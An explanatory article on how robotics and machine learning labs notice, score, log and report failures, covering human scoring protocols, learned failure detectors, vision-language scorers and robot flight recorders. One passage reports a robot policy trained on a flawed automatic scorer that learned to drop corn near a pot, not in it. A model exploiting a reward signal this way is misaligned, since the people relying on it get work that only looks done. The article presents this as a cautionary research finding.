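# How robotics and machine learning labs detect, record and report failures

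## What counts as a failure, and where can one disappear?

Researchers in robotics and machine learning build a system, try it on a task and change it according to what happens. In robotics the system is a machine plus a policy, the learned program that turns the machine's sensor readings into movements. In machine learning it is a model, a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. These trials often go wrong, as they do in other laboratory sciences. *The Cycle of Doubt*, an ethnography of two materials science labs by Woo and Walsh (2025), reports that around 60% of the experiments in a 1995 study by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar ran into technical problems. Papers and demonstration videos show far fewer problems.

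A trial, which papers also call a "rollout" or "episode", is one attempt at a task by a robot or a model. Someone scores it as a success, a failure or something in between. The success rate is the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials counted (the denominator), so it depends on how many trials are counted as well as how many succeed.

A training run is one complete or abandoned attempt to train a model with given data, code and settings. Chance affects the result, because the model usually starts from random values and processes its data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices, so retraining with different seeds shows how much of a result is luck. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, complain that not all authors average their scores over several runs or report the spread. If five seeds produce success rates between 62% and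 81%, a paper that reports only the 81% is accurate but misleading. The score also needs a comparison, usually with a baseline, the existing method that the new one is supposed to beat.

### Four things that can fail

Suppose a lab trains a policy to lift a cup from a table and set it on a shelf. In the seventeenth of fifty trials, the cup ends up on the floor.

When a robot drops a cup, the simplest explanation is that the attempt itself failed, perhaps because the gripper closed a centimetre too high and the cup slid out. But the equipment may have failed instead, for example if a motor overheated or the control program froze for half a second. The lab learns little about the policy from a trial with an equipment failure, so many researchers would leave it out of the count. That is reasonable when measuring how good the policy is, but a mistake when measuring how often the whole robot drops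 cups.

It takes longer to find out that an idea has failed. Suppose the lab built this policy because it expected a touch sensor in the gripper to improve the grip, but fifty trials with the sensor go no better than the baseline of fifty without it. The lab can learn this only by comparing the two sets of trials, not from a single dropped cup.

Finally, the test can be broken or can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a program records a success whenever the cup rises ten centimetres above the table. In trial 17 the cup rose fifteen centimetres and then fell, so the program would record a success. The lab would think it was measuring whether the robot can place the cup, when it was measuring only whether the robot can lift it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* gives the simpler example of a faulty thermometer whose readings are mistaken for real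 changes in temperature. In machine learning, Hicsonmez and colleagues describe models trained on the test data, and say they have seen researchers leave difficult samples out of a test. Both errors raise the score, which makes researchers more likely to tolerate them.

Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the goal of the experiment. Woo and Walsh point out that a scientist who opens a reaction chamber and finds the sample vaporised has failed if she wanted to measure it, but succeeded if she wanted to know what conditions would destroy it.

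### Four steps to public knowledge

The failure in trial 17 can be lost at any of four steps. Someone has to notice that the cup was dropped, someone has to record it, someone has to report it, and a reader outside the lab has to find the report.

A failure disappears at the first point if the student running the trials is looking at her laptop and scoring relies on the ten-centimetre rule. Nobody is hiding the failure, because nobody knows it happened. Most research on failure also omits such cases. Woo and Walsh counted cases in which something had obviously gone wrong and set aside the question of when a bad output is mistaken for ordinary data.

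Now suppose she does see the cup fall. She thinks the gripper sounded odd, so she puts the cup back and runs trial 17 again. The second attempt succeeds, and she logs that one. Several decisions like this can raise the reported success rate noticeably. If the policy fails in ten of the fifty trials, its success rate is 80%. If she attributes five of the ten failures to hardware trouble and excludes them, the rate becomes 40 out of 45, or 89%. If she repeats those five trials instead and all of them succeed, it becomes 45 out of 50, or 90%. She could defend each decision, but she makes each one knowing how the trial ended, and few people repeat a successful trial because they suspect a hardware problem.

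A logged failure can be useful even if no paper mentions it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 2016 chemistry experiment in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds of one type, vanadium selenites.

Medical researchers distinguish two ways that failures disappear at the reporting step. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, which leaves whole studies unreported. Outcome reporting bias occurs within a published study, when its authors select the favourable results to report. The EQUATOR Network's *Risk of bias in individual studies* makes the same distinction between studies that nobody submitted and results that authors omitted. If the touch sensor makes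 no difference and the lab abandons the project, trial 17 goes unreported because of publication bias. The cause is outcome reporting bias if the lab tested cups, plates and spoons but writes up only the plates and spoons.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a machine learning version of this problem, in which a researcher tries various ideas against a benchmark (a shared test) and publishes only the most promising. If twenty ideas are all worthless, and each independently has a one-in-twenty chance of beating the baseline by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the published result can't correct for the other nineteen attempts.

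The last step, in which readers find the reported failure, gets less attention. If the lab mentions the dropped cups only in one sentence of an appendix, most readers will miss it because they will just watch the video and read the abstract. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, lists "location bias" as a type of reporting bias, in which the results affect whether findings appear in journals that are easy or hard to access. Even a determined reader can have trouble. One chemist in Woo and Walsh's study tried to make a material by following a recent paper, and it never worked. She went back through earlier papers to a former colleague's dissertation and worked with that colleague in person, but still got molecules of many different sizes. The method that worked came from an even earlier member of the lab, who had done it differently.

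### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that in some experiments nobody can find out what went wrong, at least for a while. In the cup example, we have so far assumed that somebody could.

Collins began his fieldwork in 1972 among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Feiten outlines the episode in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of notes on Collins's account. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland isolated a large aluminium bar from outside vibration and fitted it with crystals that turned any remaining tremor into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed about seven detections a day, far more than theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and his critics also found fault with five of them.

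Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that the experiments alone could not settle whether Weber was wrong or the other detectors were no good. To learn whether gravitational waves arrive, physicists must build a good detector and look. But in the passage that Feiten quotes, "we won't know if we have built a good detector" until it has produced the correct outcome, and the correct outcome depends on whether the waves arrive. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. In routine work people escape it because they know the answer beforehand. A student whose thermometer reads 60 degrees in boiling water, for example, blames the thermometer. When the question is still open, researchers have no known answer to check their instruments against. In *Paper 2*, an online summary of a 1981 article, Collins describes the position of a physicist who saw nothing: "My result could indicate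 no GW or it could be my lack of skill."

An obvious solution is calibration, which means feeding the instrument a signal of known strength. Weber's critics did this with electrostatic pulses, and their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that the check works only for people who already agree that a pulse at one end of a bar resembles a wave passing through all of it. He thought Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting the comparison.

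Allan Franklin, Collins's most persistent opponent, thought this gave far too little credit to ordinary scientific reasoning. He argued that scientists check their instruments and rule out sources of error, and that those are rational grounds for trusting one result over another. Collins answers in *Paper 3* that he never called Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he makes a narrower claim: data do not settle a dispute in the short term while scientists are still ready to argue, and Weber's claims were rejected partly because certain physicists worked to get everyone to agree on which experiments had been competent. Collins readily accepted the detection of September 2015 as "the real thing". He writes that from then on, physicists could judge an experiment by whether it gave the right result.

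The narrower claim is hard to dispute, but it applies to some of the four kinds of failure more than others. A failed idea often raises a regress, whereas a dropped cup does not. If a second lab rebuilds the touch-sensing policy and sees no benefit, either the idea is wrong or the lab rebuilt the policy badly, and the inventors will tend to blame the rebuild. The second lab can strengthen its case by first matching the baseline's published score, which is roughly equivalent to calibration.

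Much then depends on whether the second lab used the original materials. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, under which a team reproduces a result when it gets the same result with the original authors' materials, such as their code, and replicates it when it gets the same result with materials it developed independently. (Other fields use the two words differently, or interchangeably.) Running the same code removes most doubts about the second team's skill, but *ReproBridge* (2026) notes that a reproducer may still have to repair a data loader or work out which settings the authors intended. Running the same code also repeats any bug in the scoring program. A replication can expose that bug, but it brings back the doubts about the second team's skill.

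A failed replication can be inconclusive and still count for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a calculation by Brian Earp and David Trafimow, which uses Bayes's theorem in this form:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure if the result is true) / P(failure if the result is false)

If a reader puts the odds that a result is true at 50 to 1, and thinks a replication is half as likely to fail if the result is true as if it is false, one failure should lower the odds to 25 to 1. In their example, ten failures in a row, with likelihood ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, lower the odds to 0.54 to 1, slightly against the result. The regress enters through the ratio, which depends on how competent the reader thinks the replicators are. A reader who thinks they are clumsy will set it near 1, and then even many failures will hardly change his mind. The calculation also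 includes only the failures that the reader hears about. If he hears about only the first three of those ten, the odds are still 14 to 1 in favour.

### Blame and tacit knowledge

Unlike Weber's case, most failures never become public quarrels. Woo and Walsh observed what happens to these failures in two materials science labs at an American university. Over about two years they made 36 visits, usually of around two hours, and asked the scientists to think aloud as they worked. They saw 38 failures to produce usable data and sorted the suspected causes into six groups: the instrument, the procedure, the quality of the material, the inherent instability of the process, nature (something about the material that nobody yet understood) and "don't care". The last group covered glitches that people ignored, or fixed without asking why the fix worked, for example by restarting a machine.

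In 5 of the 38 cases, the search for a cause began with something outside the scientist's control, such as a published method, a purchased instrument or a collaborator's sample. In the other 33, scientists started with their own work. One of them spent more than six months on a newly bought instrument before deciding that it had to go back to the manufacturer. Many problems did not reach the supervisor at first.

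Two labs in one department are too few to support a reliable percentage, and chemical synthesis is more finicky than most software. But whether researchers blame themselves or the published method matters for the four steps. A researcher who blames her own technique has nothing to report, so a method that does not work can go unchallenged even after many people have failed with it. Woo and Walsh suggest that this self-blame can delay the discovery of false results. They also found little of the negotiation that Collins described, since people mostly dealt with these failures alone, often before there were any data to argue over.

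Blame is hard to assign partly because of tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that its owner cannot fully put into words. The New York Times (2026) describes a technician, famous among colleagues for getting experiments to work, who let a chemical reaction run for 120 seconds when the protocol called for 90. She didn't know she was doing it, and the extra time improved the result. Jonathan Livny, whose lab she works in, says that very good experimenters "don't remember the 20 times they did something another way and it failed," which leaves their skill as the only trace of those failures.

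In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) find all three of Collins's types of tacit knowledge in machine learning, even though a computer does only what someone has written down. Authors omit details that they assume readers know from earlier work (relational knowledge). Practitioners can sense whether a training run is going well, which others can learn only by running the code and watching (somatic knowledge). Whole communities share tricks and conventions that no single paper spells out (collective knowledge).

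Some of the details that go missing could easily have been written down. A chemist in one of Woo and Walsh's labs spent almost a year repeating a published recipe for coating cobalt with silica. The recipe left out, among other things, how long to degas the mixture, perhaps because this seemed unimportant. The synthesis finally worked after she broke a piece of glassware and replaced it. She has managed it a couple of times and is still not sure why it worked.

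## How do robotics researchers decide that a trial has failed?

In most labs, a person decides whether a trial has failed. She puts the objects in their starting places, starts the policy, and watches until the robot finishes or gets stuck. Then she marks the trial a success or a failure and resets the scene for the next one. Most success rates for physical robots come from marks like these.

Researchers who watch the same trial can disagree about whether it failed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), gives an example involving a robot arm that learned by imitating recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Three of the researchers watched the robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated for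 a few seconds while lowering the cup, put it on the table and tipped it over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success, because they disagreed about whether the task included putting the cup down properly. If a robot poured the ice correctly in all of fifty trials but tipped the cup over in ten of them, its success rate would be 80% or 100%, depending on the scorer.

Whether a trial counts as a failure can also depend on when it ends. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested policies on real robots and in simulation, and was surprised to find that turning a mug upright worked more often in the real world. The operator chose when to stop the real trials, whereas the simulator stopped every trial at a fixed time. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, the real success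 rate dropped to a similarly low level, which suggests that some of the failed simulated trials would probably have succeeded with more time.

### Starting positions

Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for folding a T-shirt. They laid the shirt out in five starting positions, numbered 0 to 4, and ran each policy five times from each. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its trials and policy B in 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from positions 0, 1 and 2. All the failures came from positions 3 and 4, where A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. The starting position mattered far more than the policy. If the lab had tested A only on positions 1 and 2, and B only on 3 and 4, A would have scored 100% and B 50%.

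Before somebody reorganised the lab, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from positions 0, 1, 3 and 4. Afterwards, the researchers ran it twice more from each position, and it failed all eight times.

Could this have been bad luck? Suppose the reorganisation made no difference. Then the 28 trials form a single batch with 13 successes and 15 failures, and only chance determined which eight of them came last. There are 3,108,105 ways to choose eight trials out of 28, and 6,435 of those choices contain nothing but failures. So

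P(all eight fail) = C(15, 8) / C(28, 8) = 6,435 / 3,108,105 ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 480. This is Fisher's exact test in its one-sided form, which counts only outcomes at least as bad as the observed one (and nothing is worse than 0 out of 8). The easy positions make bad luck look even less likely. From positions 0 and 1, the policy had succeeded in all ten earlier trials and then failed in all four later ones. If the reorganisation made no difference, the chance of all four failures coming last is 1 in 1,001.

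The calculation doesn't identify the cause. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suspect that the scene no longer looked enough like the training data, which could happen if the lighting changed or the camera shifted slightly. The calculation also treats the eight trials as independent, so it can't rule out a temporary fault that affected all of them. Still, the matched positions made it easier for the researchers to notice that something had changed. If they had tested A before the reorganisation and B after it, they might well have concluded that B was useless.

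### A protocol for human scorers

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the first trial. For example, "The robot poured the ice into the sink" is too loose. Their improved version also requires the robot to pour out all the ice and return the cup to the table without tipping it over.

The person who designed the behaviour should define failure, and somebody else should score the trials, because the author of a definition can fill gaps in it without noticing, whereas a stranger has to ask what it means. By contrast, *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, a 2025 study of robot training data, reports that its scorers also developed the rubric, so that they would understand it deeply. They did not know which policy they were watching, and one person scored all the trials of a given task. Using a single scorer probably made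 the scores consistent within each task, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would have given the same ones.

Next, the scorer matches the objects' starting positions across trials. She can lay a saved image of the scene over the live camera view and move the objects until the two line up, or she can mark the positions on the table. She then runs the competing policies in mixed order within one session, so that a change in sunlight affects them all about equally. She doesn't know which policy is running, so that she isn't tempted to suspect the hardware only when the one she favours fails.

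The people who recorded the demonstrations should not run the tests. They know how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well, and may do so without meaning to. *SiMDex* (2026), which tested policies for robot hands, went further. Trained operators, independent of the authors, ran and scored every trial without knowing which method they were testing. This was especially important because the operators also had to judge when to switch the robot's instructions mid-trial.

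People can agree very well on whether a trial failed if the outcome is visible and the rule is clear. The TRI LBM Team ran blind, randomised trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. The second scores differed from the first on 2.31% of the success marks and 6.25% of the answers to more detailed questions. *EndoRSI* (2026), on policies for an endoscopic robot, reports no disagreement between the live record and an outside evaluator who scored 546 trials from video. The researchers had first merged an additional outcome category into failure, which removes one source of dispute.

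Even a perfectly scored success rate depends on how hard the lab made the task. The TRI LBM Team deliberately aimed for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and therefore puts more weight on the comparisons than on the absolute numbers. (How many trials a comparison needs is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

### Sub-goals

A single mark per trial leaves out most of what the scorer saw, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues have the scorer answer a rubric of yes-or-no questions about the steps of the task and about mishaps such as collisions.

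In one task, two robot arms pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. Policy C completed the task in only 4 of 23 trials (17%), but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. It lifted the pancake off the surface in just five, so 18 of its 19 failures happened at that step. A researcher who saw only the 17% might throw away a policy that needs improvement in one movement.

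The rubric is also useful when the totals are nearly equal. In another comparison, two policies successfully placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials each. Six of the first policy's seven failures were bad grasps or early drops. The second policy picked up the bar every time, and all six of its failures came from moving away from the tray or putting the bar somewhere else. These problems probably need different fixes, and a user might mind one much more than the other.

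### Scoring with a formula

For some questions, a program can do the checking. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. They demonstrate it on a task in which a robot arm pushes a bowl across a table, preferably without touching the table itself:

□((contact > 100) → (z > 0.25))

The box means "at every moment of the trial", and the arrow means "if … then". *Contact* is the reading of a sensor on the end of the arm. The reading is around 20 when the arm touches nothing and above 500 when it touches something. *z* is the height of the end of the arm above the table. So the end of the arm must be higher than 0.25 whenever it touches something.

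The same formula also measures by how much a trial satisfied or broke the rule, a number called the robustness. At each moment, the program takes the larger of (100 − contact) and (z − 0.25), and the trial's robustness is the lowest of these values. If the arm touches the bowl and its lowest height during contact is 0.27, the robustness is 0.02, a narrow pass. If that height is 0.22, the robustness is −0.03, a violation.

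When the robot misses the bowl completely and the arm never touches anything, the robustness is about 100 − 20 = 80, the highest score in the experiment. The logic is correct, because a rule about contact can't be broken without contact. But reading the score as a measure of success would be the same kind of mistake that the lab made with its ten-centimetre rule for cups. One of the six policies missed the bowl in nine trials. A second formula requiring contact at some point would catch those misses.

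Formulas also require measurements. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can check almost any rule in simulation. A real kitchen has no sensor to detect whether all the ice is in the sink.

### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

Several groups have trained programs to recognise failures from camera images. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that training such programs on many examples of failure is impractical because there are too many ways to fail. Even in the simple task of putting a square on a peg, the square can slip out of the gripper early or late, land at several different angles, or stay on the table.

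The failure detector FAIL-Detect learns only from successful demonstrations. A neural network turns the camera images and the robot's joint readings into a single score, which rises as the situation becomes less like the demonstrations. The detector raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

To set the threshold, researchers run more successful trials and look at their scores. In a simple version of this step, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score from each of these calibration trials and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those peaks. The lab therefore accepts a false alarm in roughly one of every ten successful trials. A lower threshold would catch more failures but also interrupt more successful trials.

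Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over the course of the trial, since a score that is normal while the robot grasps a towel may be strange while it reaches for one. At each time *t*, they add a margin *h* to the average score of the successful trials:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

They choose the margin by conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the rate of false alarms below a level the user picks. The guarantee holds only if new trials resemble the calibration trials, and it does not limit the number of missed failures.

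FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 74% on real robots folding towels and wiping up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so a detector that always raises the alarm gets 50%. The 74% somewhat overstates the accuracy a lab could expect, because it averages the best result among several scoring methods in each setting, and a lab would have to choose a method beforehand.

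Performance got worse when the researchers changed the scene, for example by crumpling the towel and adding a blue spatula. With the old thresholds, most scoring methods flagged nearly everything, including successes. Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That might be reasonable for a robot in a home, but it changes the definition of success after the trials, which the human protocol is designed to prevent.

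Detectors of this type flag anything unusual, and unusual events are often harmless. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives the example of a fly landing on the table. The paper's system, FIDeL, therefore adds a second stage. When the first stage flags something, a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) receives a task description, the current image, the matching image from a successful demonstration, and a heatmap of the suspicious area. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

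FIDeL caught 85.8% of the moments that people had labelled as failures and correctly passed 74.8% of the others. Its second stage, a filter, prevented many false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures. The system has particular trouble with tasks that depend on order, because each image can look normal even when a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence.

### Vision-language models as scorers

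A vision-language model can also score the whole video by itself. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million recordings, including failed attempts, to estimate how far a robot has got with its task. If the estimated progress falls over several frames, the system reports a failure. They tested it on 100 trials of seven tasks in scenes it had not trained on. People had marked 70 of the trials as failures. The team also tested two other models built for scoring robots, VLAC and RoboReward, and a small general-purpose model, GPT-5-mini. Averaged over the tasks, the results were:

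| Detector | Failures caught | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 95% | 10% |
| Robometer | 77% | 70% |
| RoboReward | 69% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 100% |

A single error rate is not enough to judge these models. VLAC caught almost every failure, but only because it flagged almost every trial. GPT-5-mini rarely flagged anything, so it never raised a false alarm. Robometer balanced the two kinds of error best, but on towel folding it caught 54% of failures and passed 56% of successes, hardly better than guessing. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 successful trials across seven tasks. Liang and colleagues also note that their model cannot detect contact forces or grip firmness until the effects become visible.

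Newer models do better, at least on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a scorer that estimates the probability of success from ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other cameras. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on new recordings of a type of robot arm it had trained on, but only 78.2% on recordings from labs and setups that were not in its robot training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dropped from 93.3% to 77.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.9% to 73.9%, though these two models received only four frames, so the comparison with RoboJev isn't quite fair. Chen's special training didn't help in the unfamiliar labs, where the model Chen started from scored 79.4%.

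### Can a detector replace the human scorer?

An automatic detector might soon be able to decide whether a trial has failed, at least for a single task in a single lab. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) trained a detector for an industrial job in which two robot arms pick up a reel of electronic parts, pass it across and stack it. They supplemented 66 real recordings with 75 generated videos of failures, which they made by transferring the motion of real failures into other scenes. The detector caught 33 of 36 failures in a new recording session and raised no alarms in 41 trials without a failure.

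This result is impressive, but the researchers corrected labels and excluded some recordings after inspecting false positives. Checking only one type of error tends to raise the score, as does repeating only the failed trials. The same method also produced models that were only 54% to 59% accurate at judging whether a robot had placed a vial and a test tube in a rack.

Current detectors are not good enough to replace human judges in general. In Chen's test, the best systems got roughly one trial in five wrong in unfamiliar labs, with successes and failures weighted equally. The TRI LBM Team's human checkers disagreed with about one success mark in 43. These are different measures on different tasks, but the gap is large.

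Errors at this rate can hide the differences that researchers want to measure. Suppose a lab used Robometer, with its average error rates, to score the two shirt-folding policies. A policy with true success rate *p* would get a reported rate of

0.70p + 0.23(1 − p) = 0.23 + 0.47p

because the detector passes 70% of successes and also lets through 23% of failures. The true rates of 72% and 80% would become about 57% and 61%. The gap shrinks by more than half, so the lab would need many more trials to detect it. If the detector is better at noticing drops than misplaced objects, it could even rank two policies in the wrong order.

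A lab can correct for error rates only if it has measured them on its own robots and tasks. *OSCAR* (2026), which used a vision-language model to score generated robot videos, first checked the model against human marks on 100 real clips, half of them successes. The model matched the human marks on 78 clips. It passed only 33 of the 50 successes and wrongly passed 5 of the 50 failures, so its scores would have given a success rate of 38% instead of 50%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that high average agreement can hide rare but critical errors. They recommend reporting both error rates and continuing to have people label a sample.

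The errors do more damage if a lab trains a policy on the detector's output. Liang and colleagues trained a policy this way, using RoboReward, on a task that began with putting corn into a pot. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the corn landed near the pot instead of in it. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

Sometimes a video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded, though a scorer standing next to the robot could walk around the table and check. Chen had one person label 200 clips that robot users had shared publicly. For 65 of them, the labeller could not tell whether the robot had succeeded, and Chen left those clips out of the accuracy figures.

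## What record do robotics labs keep of failures?

Suppose the student in the cup example marks trial 17 as a failure, and a month later a colleague wants to know why the cup fell. Whether she can find out depends on what the lab saved. It might have any of these:

| Record | What she can work out from it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | Where the arm and gripper were at each moment | How hard the fingers pressed on the cup |
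| Program output | Which step the software had reached, and any error that a programmer thought to report | Faults that nobody expected |
| Video | How the cup fell | The commands sent to the motors, and anything hidden behind the gripper |
| Spreadsheet of outcomes | The success rate, and which policy was running | Why a trial failed |
| Repair notes | Which part broke and what fixed it | Failures that needed no repair |
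| Memory | Odd noises, hunches and fixes that didn't work | Most ordinary trials, and how many there were |

*DROID* (2024), a large dataset made up mostly of human demonstrations, contains sensor readings taken 15 times a second from three stereo cameras, the arm's seven joints and the gripper. Each recording also includes a description of the task, the camera calibration, the name of the building and an ID for the person who collected it. With a log like this, the colleague could check whether the gripper closed too high, but she would have more trouble telling whether the cup was slipping. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* that touch sensors are still not standard in robot datasets, and that cameras give only indirect evidence of force and slip.

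Program output depends on what a programmer decided to print. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still recommends good print statements, along with messages coloured by severity and a time-stamped record of selected variables that engineers can scroll through as plots. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns that heavy logging can slow a system down, while sparse logging gives an incomplete picture and can cause false alarms.

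The same trade-off comes up when an AI reads the log. In *ASPIRE* (2026), AI agents debug robot programs. An agent may miss the step that failed if it has too little evidence, but too many images can distract it from the cause. The system therefore saves the inputs, outputs and status of each call to a perception, planning or control function, with images from just before and after the call instead of the full video.

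### What roboticists use

*Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports on an online survey sent to robotics mailing lists in January 2015. The survey received 61 complete answers and 141 incomplete ones, some from people who only opened the welcome page. Participants had worked in robotics for 5.8 years on average, and 86% were researchers or PhD candidates at universities.

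Participants rated how often they used each kind of tool, from "never" to "always". To watch a running robot, they relied most on programs that draw what the robot senses, followed by basic operating system tools and log files. To find the cause of a fault, they mostly used print statements, log files and simulation. They rarely used automatic fault detectors or system health dashboards, although both are well established in large computer systems that need to be dependable. A live drawing helps only the person watching it, unless somebody saves the data behind it.

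The survey also asked how long the robots ran between failures. The answers fell into two groups, minutes to a few hours and days to weeks. Wienke and Wrede could not explain the gap. Some participants may have worked on more mature robots, and some may have counted idle time even though the question told them not to. The researchers found no significant relationship between the answers and the monitoring or debugging tools participants used.

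People may also have disagreed about what to count. Participants rated hardware as the most frequent cause of system failures, followed by problems such as configuration and coordination between programs. But of the 21 who described a typical bug, 10 gave a basic programming error, such as a memory leak. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers notice these errors immediately and treat them as part of the work, not as failures of the system. If so, a lab could unintentionally leave some of its most common failures out of its count. Two of the 21 described a bug that they never understood or solved only by accident.

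These results come from volunteers' memories. People with an interesting failure to report may have been more likely to answer, and the mailing lists mostly reached academics. The survey is nearly twelve years old, so it predates the learned policies described in the last section.

Newer studies cover testing more than record-keeping. In *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), 85% of 82 robotics developers had used simulation for testing, and 60% of those had used it in automated tests. In *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), developers of service robots said they test a lot in the real world, partly because simulations are inaccurate, but they still ranked robustness and validation as their biggest challenges.

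*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of research on testing robot software, finds that most of the work concerns late tests of whole systems, with much less on early tests of single components. Good logs matter more in whole-system tests because an engineer doesn't already know roughly where to look, as they would after a single component failed its test. If a cup ends up on the floor, the cause could be the camera, the policy, the motors or the table.

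### Logging every breakdown

A running log gives better failure rates than memory does, because it covers the uneventful hours as well as the breakdowns. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, collected failure data from 13 robots of seven models over two years. On average, the robots ran for 8 hours between failures, and their availability was below 50%. Engineers usually define availability as

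availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time out of service)

using averages for both times. If Carlson and Murphy used this definition, the average failure put a robot out of service for more than eight hours. A success rate would not reveal this, because a robot in the repair shop runs no trials and so adds nothing to the denominator.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used by the military or in urban search and rescue, including one study of the rescue effort at the World Trade Center. The average time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours, and one set of field tests had 35 failures in 32 days. The main cause varied between studies, so a lab can't safely use someone else's log to predict what will break on its own robot. In one study, half of the failures came from the effectors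 (the parts that move the robot or act on objects), while in another 54% came from the control system.

Carlson's master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), gives the same range of 6 to 20 hours and adds that the figure depends on what counts as a failure. In the studies that looked at repairs, people could fix about two-thirds of the failures in the field. A log that included only robots sent back to the workshop would have missed most of the failures.

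These averages fall in the gap between Wienke and Wrede's two groups. I would not read much into that, since the robots were different and the definitions probably were too. The figures are also over twenty years old, so they are a poor guide to how often robots break today.

### A black box for robots

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes an early prototype of a device like an aircraft's flight recorder, for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. The recorded data is meant to let someone elsewhere diagnose a fault, because a technician will not always be on site.

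The prototype is a small computer (a Raspberry Pi) attached to the robot. It is designed to have its own power supply and not to interfere with the robot's operation. It reads the messages sent between the robot's parts, which may arrive in several formats and at different rates. For each source, a filter discards insignificant changes, converts the rest to a common format and stores them in a database on a memory card. For example, a message about the robot's position becomes a row with a timestamp, three coordinates and the orientation. If a message has no timestamp, the recorder adds the time from its own clock. The plan is to copy the data to a central server when the robot finishes a job and returns to its charging station.

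Small monitoring programs check each component. For a laser scanner, one program checks whether the computer can detect the device, and another checks whether data are arriving. An unplugged scanner should fail both checks, while a frozen one might fail only the check for data. A technician can tell these faults apart from the results without visiting the hospital.

The recorder stores data only from the sources listed in its configuration file. A filter that discards small changes could also discard early signs of a slow fault, such as a motor gradually losing strength. Mitrevski and colleagues note that a robot may need a larger drive to save camera images. Without images, a black box could record everything the motors did in trial 17 but not what happened to the cup.

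### Why imitation learning threw failures away

Labs that train policies also keep recordings as training data, and for a long time they had little reason to keep the failures. In a simple version of imitation learning, where a policy copies a person's demonstrations, training makes this number as small as possible:

loss = average of (policy's action − demonstrator's action)²

The formula averages over every recorded moment in the same way whether or not the demonstration succeeded, so a recording of someone dropping a cup teaches the policy to drop cups. The simplest solution is to delete the recording and demonstrate the task again.

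Ye and colleagues write that failed and mediocre trials are "frequently discarded or only coarsely labeled". This is a judgement about the field, not a count. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of robot policies, compares itself with eight other tests on real robots and finds that none had released its trials with success and failure labels. Its team chose the eight, and the comparison makes their own release look good, but the result is consistent with Ye and colleagues' judgement.

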